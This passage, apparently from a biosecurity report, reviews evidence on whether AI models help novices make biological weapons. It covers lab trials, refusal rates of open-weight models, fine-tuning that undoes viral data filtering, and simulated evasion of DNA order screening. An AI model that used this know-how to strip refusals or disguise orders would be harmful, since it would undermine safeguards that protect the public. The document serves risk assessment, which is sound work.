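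The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one. The researchers had expected about 19% of people to finish without models and 40% with them. Because so few finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also did not test two major obstacles for a real attacker, obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

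High test scores had suggested that the models would do better. OpenAI's o3, which participants could use, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Unlike experts, novices often cannot tell when an answer is wrong and ask a better question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a pipette.

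In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a stronger result, a fivefold improvement. The smaller increase in likelihood makes sense if other barriers remain and some outbreaks would come from people who need no help.

### Bad advice as well as inexperience

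*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, found that the novices' instructions were often wrong. This counts against the simple explanation for the result, that novices had good instructions but lacked practical skill. The reanalysis used participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. That task began with choosing components, which people could do entirely on a computer.

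Sixty people with language models requested materials for this task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many had requested several components and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 were using the wrong components and four more were using the wrong method. The other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

If all 60 had made the right choices and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, bad advice caused some of the failures that had looked like a lack of practical skill, and better models can correct it even if novices are no more skilled. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written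 questions.

### How far models have moved on

Participants in the laboratory trial mainly used Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available before the trial ended. The researchers had the models' safety filters for dangerous requests switched off. All were closed models, but open-weight models have since overtaken them in general ability, so the trial is now out of date for open-weight models as well as closed ones.

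The gains since then have been clearest on computer-based work. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of practical molecular biology, AI agents matched or exceeded experts. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many older test questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real risks. Models are also getting better at interpreting raw results from routine experiments, though OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) still identifies weaknesses in the company's newest models.

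Machines may eventually do more of the practical work as well. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. People built the laboratory, prepared the supplies and fixed some of the breakdowns, and its demonstrations did not involve cells or animals. A person using such a laboratory might need less skill, but its operator could refuse the request.

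No published laboratory trial seems to have repeated the 2025 experiment with models from late 2026, so the 1.4-fold estimate is better evidence of what models could do in mid-2025 than of what they can do now.

### What open-weight models know and refuse

Open-weight models already do well on written tests of dangerous biology. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the American developer Reflection AI published with its first open-weight model, compares 13 open-weight models on questions about laboratory work with human pathogens. The models scored between 48% and 61%. SecureBio, which wrote the test, says a score of 31% is above the median expert's.

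Many of these models also already answer most high-risk biology requests. Of 398 such requests, Beam refused 64.6%, and two other models refused 77.1% and 61.3%. The remaining ten, including GLM-5.2, refused 35.9% or fewer, so a user would gain less from removing their refusals than from removing Beam's. Further specialist training may not add much either. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss this way, the model gained less than five points on every biology test.

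CAISI, a US government body, reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2 in July 2026. It found that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. Published tricks for getting round refusals often made the model's answers less detailed. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

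Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert gave a score of zero to nine people in the Beam group and eight in the Kimi K3 group. The average scores were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but a single score of 56 accounted for about 85% of the Kimi K3 total.

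The company concluded that neither model offers material help to a novice, but the trial is weak evidence for this. It had no group working without AI, so it could compare the two models with each other but not with a search engine. With ten people in each group, it could also easily miss substantial help that a model gives to one person in twenty. And if Beam scored lower partly because it refused requests, that part of the gap would disappear in an uncensored copy.

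Models may also help people obtain materials. DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences, and Reflection AI ran a simulation to test whether open-weight models could get round this screening. The best model's attempts scored 46% on average. This suggests that suppliers should not rely on customers being unable to disguise an order. However, the test covered only ten sequences and nobody ordered any DNA, so it does not show that a real supplier would have missed them.

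### Biological models trained without viruses

Some open-weight models work with biological data instead of text. A protein language model, for instance, learns patterns in protein sequences and can help predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Researchers use such models to develop medicines. Several developers have left data on viruses out of the training data to make the models less useful for designing dangerous viruses.

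In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models with and without viral data to test how well filtering works. Leaving out viruses made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but hardly affected other tasks, and the difference grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance, and the computing cost at most about $80 even for the largest model, which had three billion parameters. Someone would also need the right data and the skill to use it.

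*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che et al., 2025) reports more mixed results for Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi from its training data. Fine-tuning on some viruses for less than an hour on one processor made the model familiar with closely related species that it had not seen. It improved much less on more distant relatives, and in one case did not improve significantly even after far more training.

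Recovering the missing knowledge does not necessarily make a model dangerous. After about 29 hours of processor time, the correlation between Evo 2's predictions about mutations in human viruses and laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164 (1 is a perfect ranking). That nearly matched a model trained without the filter, but was still poor. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a review by an American nonprofit, also notes that such models struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations. For now, the models' poor predictions probably limit misuse more than the filters do, but this protection will shrink as the models improve.

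Biological AI models are most useful to people who already understand biology. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents can now do some design work themselves, which lets more people use these models and lets experts test many more designs. A developer that assesses a biological model on its own could therefore underestimate what someone can do by combining it with a capable open-weight language model.

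### What a few quiet years can show

No terrorist is known to have used AI to carry out a major biological attack. It is tempting to conclude that the risk is low, but a few quiet years are likely whether the risk is low or fairly high. If the chance of an attack is p each year, the chance of n years without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose someone thinks yearly chances of 1% and 5% are equally plausible. The table shows how their view should change as years pass without an event.

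| Years without an attack | Chance of this at 1% a year | Chance of this at 5% a year | Belief that the true figure is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 50% |
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 49% |
| 4 | 96% | 81% | 46% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 11% |

Four years without an attack since ChatGPT came out should lower this person's belief in the higher rate only from 50% to 46%. Yet the chance of at least one attack over the next ten years is about 10% at the lower rate and 40% at the higher one.

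Even this overstates the evidence from the quiet years, because it assumes that the risk stayed the same. A quiet year when people had only GPT-4 is weak evidence about the risk when anyone can download Kimi K3. The five quiet months since Kimi K3's release would barely move the belief from 50%.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for judging future risks only by past experience. It proposes that analysts work systematically through possible catastrophes, including ones that have never happened. This helps them avoid overlooking a danger, but a detailed scenario is not evidence that an attack is likely. Failed plots, arrests and suspicious orders would be better evidence, because they are more common than catastrophes and show whether people are attempting attacks and where they get stuck.

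### Why past groups failed

People who doubt that AI will change much can point to a longer record. Over the past 50 years, no terrorist group has killed large numbers of people with a biological weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. If the risk was constant over those 50 years, the absence of a mass-casualty attack is strong evidence against a yearly chance of 5%, as the last row of the table shows.

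Most groups have also had little reason to try biological weapons. A May 2026 article from the US Military Academy's Combating Terrorism Center argues that terrorists favour technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. A group that wants to kill people can use guns, vehicles or bombs, and under the rule for who acts, it chooses the route with the highest value. A model that makes biological weapons somewhat easier to produce will not change that choice unless those weapons become a better option than a bomb.

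*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, similarly predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. It predicts that terrorists will rely on existing commercial and open models rather than build their own.

Some causes of past failures would remain even with a perfect adviser. A group would still have to keep its work secret, stay united under pressure and find somewhere to do it. But a language model could reduce the number of people a plot needs, by giving one person advice that would otherwise have to come from several specialists. A smaller group is easier to keep secret, so AI might indirectly make secrecy less of a barrier.

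The argument from past preferences is strongest for groups with ordinary political aims, because an epidemic would also kill their supporters and could easily harm those aims. It is weaker for the rare person or cult that wants mass death for its own sake, because a bomb is a poor substitute for a pathogen. The Hudson Institute, in a study of how the Islamic State and similar groups adopt technology, calls for a sober view of the threat but still advises counterterrorism agencies not to overlook rare, extreme events or open-source AI. The five determined actors in the invented example would be too many to ignore if even one of them wanted mass death for its own sake.

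### Imagining the first attack in advance

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask what led to it. In October 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors published the Belfer Center paper *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack. It describes two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur.

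This approach spreads responsibility beyond the attacker. With an open-weight model, a developer might publish the weights without testing a modified version, a website might host an uncensored copy, and a government might fail to require DNA suppliers to screen their orders. Correcting any one of these mistakes might stop an attack, even if none of them would cause one alone.

Testable predictions also avoid the problem that arose over hacking, where people could describe the same autumn as "fine" or as "chaos". But predictions about how a first attack will happen cannot be properly checked until one has happened. Governments must decide before then how much to spend on screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling protective equipment, all of which would also help against attackers who do not use AI.
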